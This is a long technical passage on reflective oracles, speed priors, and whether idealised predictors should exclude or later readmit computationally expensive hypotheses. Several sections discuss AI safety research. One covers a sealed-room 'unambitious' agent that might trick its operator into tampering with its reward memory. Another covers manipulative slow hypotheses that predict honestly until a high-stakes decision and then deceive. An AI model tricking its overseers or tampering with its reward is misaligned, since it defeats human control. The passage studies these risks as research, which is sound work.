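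A machine consults this imaginary oracle by submitting the description of a machine T that can flip coins, a history of bits, and a number p. The oracle answers yes if T's probability of printing a 1 after that history is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. T may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. This causes no contradiction if the oracle can answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the machine prints a 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never print a 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no,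 and the machine would always print a 1. The only consistent value is therefore q = 1/2, which makes the probability of a 1 exactly 1/2.

A predictor can find any machine's probability of printing a 1 by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) stress in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this procedure uses only the machine's description and never runs the machine. A predictor can therefore ask about itself without simulating itself simulating itself. If a machine sometimes runs forever without printing anything, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so their probabilities always sum to 1.

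Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a Bayesian mixture of all machines that use a given reflective oracle, and showed that a machine with the same oracle can compute the mixture. The mixture is therefore one of its own hypotheses, and it gives every other hypothesis in the class a fixed positive prior weight. Without an oracle, no computable predictor can both belong to the class of computable hypotheses and give every other hypothesis in that class a fixed positive weight.

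Several such agents can then reason about one another. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), agents that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The oracle supplies the randomness in their play. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who must learn each other's strategies also approach an equilibrium in a repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing sides almost at random.

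Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. It predicts its future actions just as it predicts observations, and picks the next action that looks best given those predictions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's real policy was among the policies it considered, and the reflective class satisfies this assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to groups of agents. It shows that idealised agents that start from a Solomonoff prior, and treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about, can form consistent predictions of each other.

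*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) contains the result that bears most directly on self-approval. It considers hypotheses that start from the predictor's own forecasts and revise some of them, such as "use the predictor's forecast, except after ten ones in a row, when the probability of another 1 is 0.9". If a program of k bits can carry out the revision, the revision lowers the predictor's total log loss by at most about k bits plus a constant that doesn't depend on the revision. For example, if the rule about ten ones takes 200 bits to write down, adopting it can lower the total loss by at most about 200 bits plus the constant.

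Kusum's bound limits the total loss that the reflective predictor could save through certain revisions of its own forecasts. This is much stronger than the self-approval of an ordinary Bayesian, because the limit holds on every sequence, including sequences to which the predictor gave a tiny probability. A predictor with a cutoff has no such limit. On its diagonal sequence, where each bit is the one to which it gave the lower probability, the very short revision "swap the two probabilities" may save some loss on every bit, and the total may grow without limit. If somebody chose bits against the reflective predictor in the same way, the swap would also save something at each step, but because the total saving is limited, the forecasts would have to approach 1/2. The predictor would still lose about one bit per observation.

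Kusum also shows that the reflective predictor learns the copying rule on which joint AIXI's predictor can fail. If every second bit repeats the one before it, the probability the reflective predictor assigns to the correct repeat tends to 1, however the other bits are generated. The proof compares the predictor with a revised version that follows the copying rule but makes the same forecasts elsewhere, which is possible because the revised version is also in the class. The same method works for random rules, which remain an open problem for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor.

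### What is left with finite computing power

All these results are relative to a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter admire the reflective version of AIXI, but they say its serious limitation is that it still has unbounded computing power, which leaves its treatment of self-improvement unclear. This limitation is decisive for the question of heavy hypotheses, because the predictor learns about a machine by querying the oracle, and ten queries about a machine that would run for a century take no longer than ten about one that finishes in a second. Dropping a slow hypothesis would save such an agent no time, so it has no motive to do so. Its satisfaction with its prior therefore tells us little about an agent that must spend time on every step of computation.

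A defender could reply that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a reflective oracle that a program can approximate. At stage k, the program looks for answers to the first k questions, rounded to a grid that becomes finer at each stage. It runs each machine for k steps with these provisional answers and checks that no answer contradicts what the machines have printed. If no consistent refinement of the earlier answers exists, it changes them. It revises each answer only finitely often, so the answers converge.

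Stopping this search at a deadline brings back both problems that the oracle removed. A machine that needs more than k steps prints nothing at stage k, so the check doesn't restrict the answers about it. The program may answer that the machine will certainly print a 1, or that it will certainly print a 0, and either answer passes the check. The agent's opinion of a slow hypothesis is then arbitrary, which is hardly better than a cutoff. At a later stage, the program may also reverse an answer the agent has already relied on, including one about the agent itself. This can happen without a new observation, so the agent is again open to the trade with the ticket.

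The agent and its successor may also stop the search at different stages. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all use the same reflective oracle, but they consider the assumption sensible for a single agent that models itself and its environment. A successor on faster hardware falls between these cases. It would get further in the search before each deadline and could hold different provisional answers, so the agent's model of it could be wrong about the slow programs that the faster hardware was meant to reach.

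Self-improvement may make the successor harder to model in another way. Wyeth speculates that one can write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, and that it will learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. The reasoning draws partly on Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn very complex sequences must itself be a long program, and partly on the point that a description with all its regularities removed is indistinguishable from random bits to anyone who can't decode it. A commenter on the essay objects that programs could keep a good deal of readable structure as they grow, but grants that readable structure does not always make behaviour predictable. If Wyeth is right, an agent with a short, clear prior would have to judge a successor much longer and more complicated than itself. It could measure the successor's log loss on past data. But if a slow hypothesis and some quick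 one have made the same predictions so far, this test can't show whether the successor has kept the slow one.

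## Is an agent that excludes expensive hypotheses making a mistake?

An agent's approval of its own prior is no evidence that the prior is right, so a mistake in the prior would have to show up elsewhere, either in the agent's predictions or in its beliefs about parts of the world it never observes. An agent that declines to run a slow program because the answer isn't worth the computation makes neither mistake, since it may still think the program is very probably true. The dispute is about agents that treat slowness as a reason to think a program is false. A speed prior gives programs less probability the slower they are, and a hard cutoff gives no probability to any program that exceeds a time limit.

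### Does the universe look cheap to compute?

Wei Dai made the main argument against such a penalty in a parenthetical remark during a 2025 online exchange with Cole Wyeth. Dai wrote that our observable universe already seems "wasteful" and doesn't look like a sample from a distribution that penalises size or resource requirements. A prior that penalises computation would lead us to expect a small world with just enough in it to produce our experiences. Astronomers instead find billions of galaxies, most of which make no difference to anyone here.

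Quantum physics adds to the apparent waste. A classical computer generally has to keep track of 2^n numbers to describe n two-state particles, which is about 2 × 10^90 numbers for 300 particles. All known general methods of simulating such a system on a classical computer take time exponential in n, although nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. The speed prior S_Kt divides a program's weight by its running time, so an exact simulation of 300 particles loses about 300 bits, and one of a million particles, far fewer than a speck of dust contains, loses about a million bits.

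How much this should count against a speed prior depends on whether a faster program also fits our observations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest program for them has 1,000 bits and takes 2^400 steps. M's log loss is then about 1,000 bits. If no other program fits, the loss of S_Kt is about 1,400 bits, and the data favour M overwhelmingly, by about 400 bits. But there might be a program of 1,100 bits that prints the same observations in 2^50 steps, because it produces the light from distant galaxies without simulating the galaxies. The loss of S_Kt is then at most 1,150 bits, and M's advantage shrinks to about 150 bits.

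A defender of the speed prior can therefore answer that we see only the light. Someone who thinks slow programs improbable will explain the light with less computation and deny that there is any waste. But the fast program must also correctly predict what a better telescope would show, how the galaxies' gravity bends light, and whatever else anyone measures. Each shortcut that has to match a new instrument's measurements probably makes the program longer. Dai's argument is stronger the more bits good shortcuts take to write down, and nobody knows how many they take.

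The quantum example also casts doubt on running time as a measure of probability. A quantum computer could simulate the 300 particles in a manageable number of steps, so the penalty of 300 bits would nearly disappear if S_Kt counted quantum steps instead of classical ones. The agent's owner has good reason to economise on classical steps because she pays for them, but what her hardware costs isn't evidence about what nature can do.

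### What Dai and Wyeth concede

The exchange between Dai and Wyeth was part of a larger discussion about whether a superintelligence would take seriously the idea that our universe is one of an infinite collection, such as all the worlds that a universal machine produces by running every program in turn. Dai thinks this idea is simple, because a collection can have a much shorter description than most of its members. For example, a short program can print every string of a million bits by counting, but a program that prints one typical string of that length must itself be about a million bits long. Dai expects the idea to count as simple under any formal definition of simplicity that doesn't explicitly penalise size or resource use. The program that runs all programs is short but needs about as much computation as a program can, so whether an agent takes the idea seriously depends largely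 on how it treats hypotheses that need a lot of computation.

Wyeth calls the argument circular. If we measure simplicity by how easily a universal machine can produce something, then of course it is simple to run every program on that machine. He takes the Solomonoff prior's predictions seriously because there are theorems about how well it predicts. But he regards the idea that the world is a machine reading random bits as a convenient fiction, which is sometimes easier to reason about than the equivalent mixture of probability distributions.

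He also doubts that any practical agent could have preferences about a whole multiverse, and thinks that one that did would lose out locally to agents that care only about our universe. This may be so, but an agent could lose resources by caring about other universes and still be right that they exist.

Wyeth and Dai each concede some points. Wyeth accepts that a collection can be simpler than any of its members, and that if our universe is a typical member of some collection, we should take seriously the possibility that the whole collection exists. He finds it hard to say whether that should affect any decision. He puts the probability that we live in a typical, and therefore simple, computable universe at about 33 per cent, and says near the end that the discussion has begun to move him a little towards Dai's view. Dai agrees that it would be presumptuous to assume that our universe is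 a computer simulation. He prefers Max Tegmark's broader proposal, in which every mathematical structure exists, because some structures may be uncomputable. He claims only that nobody has an argument that would make the probability of such a collection negligible.

Dai and Wyeth also disagree about whether our universe looks computable. Dai sees nothing in it that we couldn't break down into computable steps. Wyeth finds the evidence inconclusive, since random events with an uncomputable distribution might look to us like ordinary coin flips.

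Wyeth suggests that physicists could cast doubt on the idea of a simple computed universe by ruling out the simple programs that might be ours. He adds that this would be difficult because some small programs would have to run for a very long time before their output conflicted with anything we have observed. An agent with a cutoff never runs such programs for that long. It has no evidence against most of the hypotheses it excludes, so its certainty that they are false comes entirely from its prior. Wyeth's position doesn't support that certainty, because he trusts the predictions of the full Solomonoff prior, which includes slow programs.

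### Ways of predicting and descriptions of worlds

A program in M's sum can describe a world, including its laws, its starting state and where the agent's data appears in it, or it can just predict the data. For example, one program might predict the height of the tide by simulating the moon and every current in the ocean, while another adds up a few dozen regular waves, as printers of tide tables have long done. If both give the same heights, excluding the simulation makes the predictions no worse. A world that takes a lot of computation to simulate may be predictable with much less, and then a cutoff does not harm the agent's predictions. It does harm them when every program that predicts as well is also over the limit, as with the opponent at matching pennies who calculates what the agent will do.

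Even the most probable program may not show what kind of world the agent lives in, because its instructions are operations such as "add 1 to register A", and its output is the same however they are interpreted. If the program rounds every number to sixteen digits, it could be approximating a continuous world or describing a discrete one exactly. If it generates pseudo-random numbers, these could stand for real chance or for a hidden rule.

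This distinction settled much of an older debate about halting oracles, which can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computable hypothesis describes a world that contains one. Critics of M, citing examples of Dai's, argued that an agent with this prior could therefore never believe in an oracle, however many hard problems the oracle solved, while a human would soon be convinced. Yudkowsky answered, as he did in Dai's thread, that M's sum includes every computable way of reasoning about the universe. When a person learns to rely on the oracle, a program that reasons the same way gains weight, and M's predictions become about as good as the person's. One critic withdrew his objection after two days because he had been thinking of the programs as universes, when they only have to generate observations.

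Dai was not satisfied, and raised predictions that a person can write down but not work out. For example, a person could write "the next bit is the i-th binary digit of BB(2^100)", where BB is again the busy beaver function, but a program that calculates the number would have to be astronomically long. If the bits followed this rule, the written prediction would be perfect and M would predict badly. But the written prediction would be of little use to the person, who still wouldn't know whether to expect a 0 or a 1.

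His betting game is harder to dismiss, because the person in it does know what to do. Every round shows a 1, except rounds BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, which show a 0. Correctly betting on 0 pays so much that the bet is worth making whenever the probability of a 0 is above roughly 2^−100. After the first several 0s, M gives at least that probability to a 0 in any round whose number has a short description in terms of the numbers of the earlier 0 rounds, such as twice the last. The agent bets on 0 in those rounds and loses. When the next 0 arrives, its round number has no such short description, so the agent doesn't bet. A person who has recognised the pattern knows that twice the last number isn't the next in the series, and keeps the money. M's guarantee doesn't protect the agent, because it limits log loss, which probabilities near 2^−100 hardly affect.

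One participant objected that the person starts with an unfair advantage, the idea that the numbers might be busy beaver numbers. Someone with that idea could also apply it where it is wrong, and do worse than the agent in the many worlds where the numbers come from something else. Dai answered that the usual defence of AIXI allows the rival any initial advantage, so long as the environment is computable. His opponents had extended the defence to uncomputable environments, and the game is a counterexample to that extension. Yudkowsky granted that in such a world an agent that reasons in a logical language might make better decisions than AIXI, though not better predictions of what it will observe.

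An agent with a cutoff is in a similar position with respect to slow programs, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't cover reasoners that themselves exceed the limit. The betting game also applies to this agent. When the odds are extreme, it can have an excellent log loss and still make bad decisions because of the hypotheses it excludes.

### Parts of the world that nobody observes

Two programs can agree on every observation and still give an agent different reasons to act. Suppose one program computes a whole universe in 10^6 steps. A second program is 5 bits longer and takes 10^3 steps to compute only the part that the agent observes. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so length alone favours the first program by 32 to 1. Dividing each weight by running time multiplies the second program's relative weight by 1,000, so it is then favoured by about 31 to 1.

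| | Odds, whole universe to observed part | Probability that the rest exists | Value of a $10 benefit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by length (M) | 32 to 1 | 97% | $9.70 |
| Divided by time (S_Kt) | 1 to 31 | 3% | $0.31 |
| Cutoff at 10^5 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent can send a warning into the unobserved region for one dollar, and would value helping any inhabitants at ten dollars. It will never receive a reply. The agent sends the warning if it uses M's weights, but not if it uses S_Kt's. With the cutoff, it wouldn't spend even a cent, however many people might be there. The hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data will change these odds as long as the ratio of the running times stays the same.

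The speed prior's odds on a region also depend on whether anyone will observe it. If the agent later builds a telescope that can see the region, a program that has computed only the observed part needs extra instructions for filling in the rest on demand, which make it longer. It also has to do the postponed computation once the telescope is in use. The program therefore loses its speed advantage, and the odds return to roughly what length alone would give.

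AIXI would be indifferent between the two programs. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a designer can make it optimise any function of its sense data, but not a quality of the external universe. He posed the open problem of designing an agent that wants gliders, the small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, to exist in its world whether or not it sees them. For an agent with goals of that kind, a program that only predicts its observations can't replace one that describes the world.

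If there is a fact about whether the region exists, either the agent with the speed prior or the one with M's prior is badly wrong, and we can never tell which from their log loss. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested treating the real prior over universes as a measure of how much moral concern we would give to what happens in each, and he says that the speed prior doesn't reflect this. On this view, the agent has no false belief about the region but cares too little about its inhabitants. Either way, a designer who adopts S_Kt just to save computing time also makes the agent neglect whatever it can't see, which she may not have intended.

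Some designers exclude expensive hypotheses on purpose. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses a penalty on memory to keep an agent from taking an interest in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. It tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward.

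The agent still has to learn what its reward is, and two of its hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The first is that its reward is the number the operator enters, and the second is that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two predict different rewards only if the agent tricks the operator into going out and starting a process that later alters the memory. An agent that believed the second hypothesis might try this.

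Cohen and colleagues therefore give each hypothesis a limited memory for use during an episode and an unlimited memory for use between episodes. They multiply a hypothesis's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every cell of limited memory it uses. If β is 1/2 and a hypothesis needs 50 extra cells to track events outside the room, its weight falls by a factor of 2^50. A hypothesis avoids this penalty if it leaves the outside world frozen during the episode and catches up afterwards. An agent that plans with such a model sees no benefit in changing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, so does the probability that the agent will keep returning to dangerous models forever.

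The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin and is presented as preliminary. It comes from ten standard test environments. For each, the width of the smallest neural network that scored above the median was compared with the number of variables in the environment. The widths rise from 20 units for two variables to 400 and 1,600 for the two environments with 24. But the environment with three variables needed only 8 units, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when one environment contains another, which is what the assumption is about.

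### Slow programs that contain manipulators

The best positive argument for excluding hypotheses that need a lot of computation is that some of them may contain intelligent beings who would manipulate the agent. Christiano has speculated that much of the Solomonoff prior's weight belongs to programs in which such beings do the predicting. A short program can set up a simple cellular automaton, run it for an enormous time, and then output the bits at some location. If life evolves in the automaton, its inhabitants might work out that agents in other worlds use this prior, and that the bits they write at the right location count as a hypothesis in it. They could then predict an agent's observations correctly until it faced an important decision, and then make a false prediction that served their purposes.

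Such a program might even outweigh the honest one. An honest program needs bits to specify the laws of physics and to pick out the agent's observations from all the other events in the universe. The manipulative program may need fewer, because the inhabitants of the automaton can reason about which worlds are likely to contain someone who uses the prior for an important decision. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and takes 2^60 steps, and the manipulative one has 950 bits and takes 2^200 steps. The manipulative program then has a 50-bit advantage under M, but the honest one has a 90-bit advantage under S_Kt. A cutoff anywhere between the two running times excludes the manipulative program.

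In 2019 Cohen put an earlier version of his design up for discussion, with a penalty on computing time instead of memory. Christiano first pointed out that the penalty counted the steps a model took in each episode, but not the computation needed to produce the model. A short program could therefore calculate the right responses for a great many episodes in advance and store them in a table, and the model could then look them up with almost no penalty. Christiano estimated that the penalty would make no difference until the number of episodes exceeded BB(10^12). Cohen conceded the point and suggested counting the computation that produces the model too.

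This repair did not settle the main disagreement. Dai argued that if an exact simulation of physics takes exponential time, the agent's best model will be an efficient approximation, and the shortest way to specify a good one may be to specify a reasoner that discovers it. He compared this with a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence, because a list of solutions to all the problems on the way would be much longer. Christiano similarly argued that if the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a good fast approximation takes many more, a reasoner can start from the n bits and derive the approximation. Manipulators would then be fast as well as short, so a penalty on time would not remove them.

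Cohen replied that manipulation always takes extra computation, because a program that runs only the manipulators' prediction method is faster than one that simulates beings who decide to run that method and later to betray the agent. He was 97 per cent confident that running a method inside a simulated world at least doubles its running time, and 75 per cent confident that having to evolve life first makes it drastically slower. Dai countered that the method alone might take more bits to write down than the beings who invent it. Cohen then argued that a program for "do science" must still be shorter than one for "do science, then betray". Christiano thought that a reasoner could avoid most of the slowdown if the innermost part of one loop ran directly on the machine. Dai accepted that not every universal machine would allow a simulated being to run new code at full speed, so the choice of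 machine might matter.

Nobody proved either claim. Cohen's comparison seems right when the manipulators live in an evolved world, because simulating that world takes a lot of computation that contributes nothing to the predictions. It is less convincing for a compact reasoner written directly into the program, where betrayal might add only a few bits to the program's length and hardly any running time. Christiano saw good arguments for a penalty only in the limit where the prior ignores simplicity and counts only running time, because all reasoning then takes too long. Such a prior would also exclude honest reasoners, including any program that predicts by doing science.

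Dai argued that the right strength for the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too severe, the best model is a program that copies random bits to its output, and the agent is useless. If it is too mild, the agent may still use manipulative models. Cohen proposed starting with a severe penalty and relaxing it gradually, but Dai replied that nobody knows how wide the safe range is, or whether an agent within it would be capable enough to be useful. In Cohen's design, the penalty for a slow model is also fixed, while the model's advantage in accuracy grows with every episode. A slow but accurate model therefore eventually ranks above faster, less accurate ones, however severe the penalty, and a manipulative model that has been just as accurate might do so too.

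Manipulators lose weight whenever they lie, so they can seriously deceive the agent only a limited number of times, though one serious deception may be enough.

The discussion didn't cover whether an agent should delete slow programs for this reason, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a slow program has predicted well so far, and the agent thinks it is manipulative with probability m. Following an honest prediction gains the agent 1,000 dollars, and following a false one loses it a million. The agent should follow the program only if (1 − m) × 1,000 exceeds m × 1,000,000, which requires m to be below about one in a thousand. If the possible loss is no larger than the possible gain, following the program is worthwhile whenever m is below one half. The agent might do better still on small decisions, because manipulators waiting for an important one have to predict correctly until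 then. The risk of manipulation is therefore a much stronger reason to ignore slow programs when the stakes are high than to delete them.

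## Can an agent be built to readmit what it has excluded, and would it keep that rule?

An agent that temporarily ignores slow programs, rather than deleting them, needs a rule for readmitting them. Several such rules exist, though most were designed for other problems, such as adding a scientific theory that nobody had thought of when the data started coming in. Their guarantees apply only after a hypothesis has been admitted, and don't establish whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep the rule.

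### Raising the limit as hardware improves

The simplest rule ties the time limit to the price of computing. Suppose an agent allows each program 2^30 steps per observation and doubles that limit whenever the price of a step halves. If the price halves every two years, a program that needs 2^50 steps per observation is admitted after 20 halvings, or 40 years. As long as the price keeps halving, every program with a fixed ceiling on its steps per observation is eventually admitted. The agent's own diagonal sequence stays excluded because the number of steps needed to compute it rises with the agent's limit.

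A program that enters late also has a backlog of earlier observations to reproduce. If the machine runs the program just fast enough to keep up with new observations, the backlog never shrinks. At twice that speed, the program reproduces two observations for every one that arrives, so it clears a backlog of 1,000 while the next 1,000 come in.

### Adding a hypothesis after seeing the data

Bayes's rule has no step for adding a hypothesis. Strictly speaking, a Bayesian has to choose the hypotheses before seeing the data, which scientists seldom do. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* gives the example of Mercury's orbit, whose slow drift astronomers had measured long before Einstein found the theory that explains it. It is unclear what prior a Bayesian should then give the theory, or whether the old measurements should count in its favour.

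The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some weight for a catch-all, which stands for every hypothesis that nobody has formulated yet. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn later developed this into "open-minded Bayesianism". In one version, the agent ignores the catch-all when it makes predictions. It gives each new hypothesis some of the reserved weight and scores it on all the old data.

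*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this agent may never settle on the truth, even when the truth is already on its list. Suppose the data are fair coin flips and the list includes a fair coin. After 20 flips, somebody proposes a hypothesis that gives exactly those flips a probability of 1 and the next flip a 90 per cent chance of being 0. The fair coin gave the same 20 flips a probability of 2^−20. Even if the new hypothesis starts with only 2^−10 of the coin's weight, it now outweighs the coin by about a thousand to one, and the agent expects a 0 with a probability close to 0.9. After some more flips, somebody can propose another hypothesis tailored to the longer record. Each new hypothesis can take half of the remaining reserve, so the reserve never runs out and new hypotheses keep distorting the predictions. The gaps between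 proposals have to grow, but only slowly. In the simplest case, with half the total weight in reserve, the tenth new hypothesis needs a gap of just over 12 observations.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by setting a new hypothesis's score on the old data equal to the agent's own score. The hypothesis then enters with the share that the agent took from the reserve, and only later observations can change that share. They prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's probability for the next observation converges to the true one with probability 1, whatever false hypotheses are added later. They conjecture that its longer-range predictions also converge.

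An agent that weights programs by length needs this repair less. A program that stores 20 flips is about 20 bits longer than one that doesn't, so it starts with about 2^−20 of the shorter program's weight, which cancels the advantage it gains by predicting those flips perfectly. The counterexample works only if a new program's weight doesn't depend on how much data it has memorised. When a 20-bit program enters late because the agent previously lacked the computing resources to run it, the agent can score it on the full record without the risk of rewarding memorised data.

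De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism accommodates new hypotheses well and doesn't need to be changed for them. De Canson also argues against the usual objection, which relies on catch-alls being defective.

### What a late entry costs

Researchers in online learning study forecasters that combine the advice of many "experts", which may be any prediction programs. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, let new experts join at any time. Under log loss, the forecaster's total loss from the moment an expert enters exceeds that expert's own loss by at most

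log₂(W/w),

where w is the expert's weight and W is the sum of the weights given to all experts so far. The bound holds for any data. It rests on the same device that Sterkenburg and de Heide use, and which they borrowed from this field: before an expert enters, the forecaster treats it as having agreed with the forecaster's own predictions.

The designer can choose each expert's weight when it arrives, and the weights need not add up to 1, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance how many experts will come. If a single expert joins at step 1,000 and weights are inversely proportional to the time of entry, the bound is only about 14 bits after a million observations.

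Suppose a hypothesis h enters after 1,000 observations with 2^−10 of the total weight and predicts every bit correctly and with certainty. The other hypotheses together hold 1,023 times as much weight, so h must gain about 10 bits (log₂ 1,023) on them to outweigh them. How long this takes depends on how well the others predict.

| Probability the others give each correct bit | Loss before h enters | Further observations before h leads | Odds for h at entry if old data also counts |
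|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 bits | 10 | 2^990 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 152 bits | 66 | 2^142 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 14.5 bits | 690 | 23 to 1 |

After h enters, the agent loses at most 10 more bits in total. If h had been on the list from the beginning with the same weight, those 10 bits would have been the whole loss, so the second column shows the extra loss caused by the delay. Scoring h on the old data immediately ranks it first, but the agent can't recover the bits it has already lost.

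Admitting a hypothesis late can add much more to an agent's loss than giving it a low starting weight. In the first row, each observation made before h is admitted adds one bit, while halving h's starting weight adds one bit only once. A hypothesis admitted at the start with a weight of only 2^−100 would have added at most 100 bits, compared with 1,010 for the late arrival. If an agent can run a hypothesis, it is usually better to admit it early with a tiny weight than to wait for a reason to give it a larger one.

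*Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) compares the forecaster with the best sequence of experts, which can switch experts as the data changes. Even this stricter comparison can only use experts that have already arrived, so it does not count the 1,000 bits against the forecaster.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called logical induction, which never stops admitting new strategies. It handles logical uncertainty and can supply probabilities for unfinished programs, which the schedule FAST does not provide.

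The algorithm simulates a market in logical statements. A ticket for a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell tickets based on the prices. A new trader joins every day. Later traders have less influence, and no trader gets credit for profits it might have made before it joined. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders can earn almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no trader whose daily running time grows only polynomially can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

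This guarantee has no deadline, and the algorithm needs far more computing time than its traders do. The algorithm is computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. Its prices on that sequence approach 1/2, because otherwise a trader that always bought the cheaper side could make unlimited profits. The algorithm still loses about one bit per observation, as the reflective predictor does.

### When would the agent keep the rule?

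Suppose an agent has only coin flips on its list of hypotheses and is about to make another 1,000 predictions. Each bit of log loss costs it a dollar, and a rule for readmitting hypotheses costs one cent to run. Readmitting a useless hypothesis with 2^−10 of the weight adds at most 0.0014 bits to the agent's loss, or about a seventh of a cent. If the agent judges the rule only by its present prior, it is certain that any readmitted hypothesis will be useless. It therefore expects the rule to cost just over a cent and bring no benefit, so it deletes the rule, as in the self-approval argument.

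Now suppose the agent gives some probability q to its list being inadequate. If a newcomer like h then arrives, it saves 1,000 bits less the 10 it needs to take the lead, which is worth 990 dollars. The agent should keep the rule if

q × gain > cost,

which here requires q to be above about one in 87,000. The gain has to be an average over all the cases in which the list is inadequate, including those in which the missing hypothesis stays too expensive to run. If the rule finds that hypothesis in only one such case in a hundred, the average gain is 9.90 dollars and q has to be above one in 870. The cost of running the newcomer also comes out of the gain. The condition is ordinary expected-value reasoning, but nobody seems to have applied it in print to rules of this kind.

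If an agent trusts its current cutoff, its q is zero, and a rising time limit does not change that. When hardware gets cheaper, the agent will spend the savings on something other than a higher limit.

Reserved weight could serve as q, but only if the agent uses it when judging changes to its own code. Sterkenburg and de Heide's agent predicts as if the current list were complete, so the reserve does not affect its predictions. If it judges changes to its code in the same way, it deletes the rule. Even if it does use the reserve for those decisions, the reserve shrinks with each newcomer. A reserve of 1 per cent that loses half of what remains to each newcomer falls to about one in 100,000 after ten of them. That is below the threshold of one in 87,000, so the agent would then remove the rule, even though it had used it successfully ten times.

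The reserve also makes the agent inconsistent over time. Today it may give an event one probability if certain data arrives, then give it a different probability when that data does arrive, because a new hypothesis has been added in between. An agent that cares about such consistency has another reason to delete the rule. Bayesians disagree about how much this matters. Sterkenburg and de Heide quote Colin Howson, who answered "so what?" to this worry.

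The bound for growing sets of experts does not depend on the probability q that the list is inadequate. An agent that chooses its code to minimise its worst-case loss relative to the best hypothesis that might turn up would therefore keep the rule, because each useless new hypothesis adds so little to that loss. An agent that maximises expected value still needs q to decide whether to keep it.

Logical induction comes closer to providing its own reason to keep such a rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs, at least in the long run: if it supposes that it will assign a high probability to a statement on a specified later day, then under that supposition it already considers the statement probable. An agent with such beliefs has grounds to defer to its later self, which will have taken more traders' bets into account. But the theorem doesn't establish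 whether the agent would give anything up to keep the code that admits those traders, because it covers only beliefs.

### Where could the agent get q?

An agent could check its own record of losses. Suppose it has made 100 predictions with 90 per cent confidence each, expecting about 10 errors, and made 30. If its confidence had been justified, it would do this badly only about once in 40 million attempts, so its list is almost certainly missing something.

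The warning appears only if the losses are larger than the agent expected. An agent that treats the data as coin flips expects to lose one bit per observation, so losses at that rate give no warning, even if a heavy hypothesis is producing the data.

A more thorough statistical test might still detect a pattern. But cryptographers have shown that a test that can tell a stream of bits from coin flips can generally be turned into a predictor that does better than chance, with little extra computation. An agent that can run the test can usually run the predictor too. An estimate of q based on tests of the data therefore has much the same limit as the prior, and is least useful when the missing hypothesis takes far more computation than the agent has.

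The agent could get a better estimate from Hibbard's idea of learning from past upgrades. Suppose it has raised its time limit 20 times, and on three of those occasions a newly admitted program took the lead. Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next increase will help at 4/22, or 18 per cent. If none of the 20 increases had helped, the estimate would be 1/22. Both are far above the threshold of one in 87,000. If no increase ever helped, the estimate would fall below that threshold only after about 87,000 attempts.

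This estimate can be wrong too. A rival that knows the threshold could behave predictably until the agent gives up its rule, then switch to a pattern that takes a lot of computing to detect. But q only has to stay above a small number for as long as the rule is worth having, even if it is inaccurate.

The agent also has to use q when it reviews its code. If its prior explicitly includes the hypothesis that some later newcomer will save it hundreds of bits, the agent expects to lose by deleting the rule, so the self-approval argument supports keeping it.

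### Open-minded updateless agents

A newly admitted hypothesis changes the agent's predictions, and may also change what the agent thinks it should have decided earlier. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looks best by its original prior and sticks to it whatever it observes. According to LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, this works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but in some senses such an agent does not learn.

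In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a version of updatelessness that allows for hypotheses the agent had not conceived of, in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When the agent thinks of a new hypothesis, it uses its current judgment to work out what prior it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that this revised prior recommends, as far as its past actions still allow.

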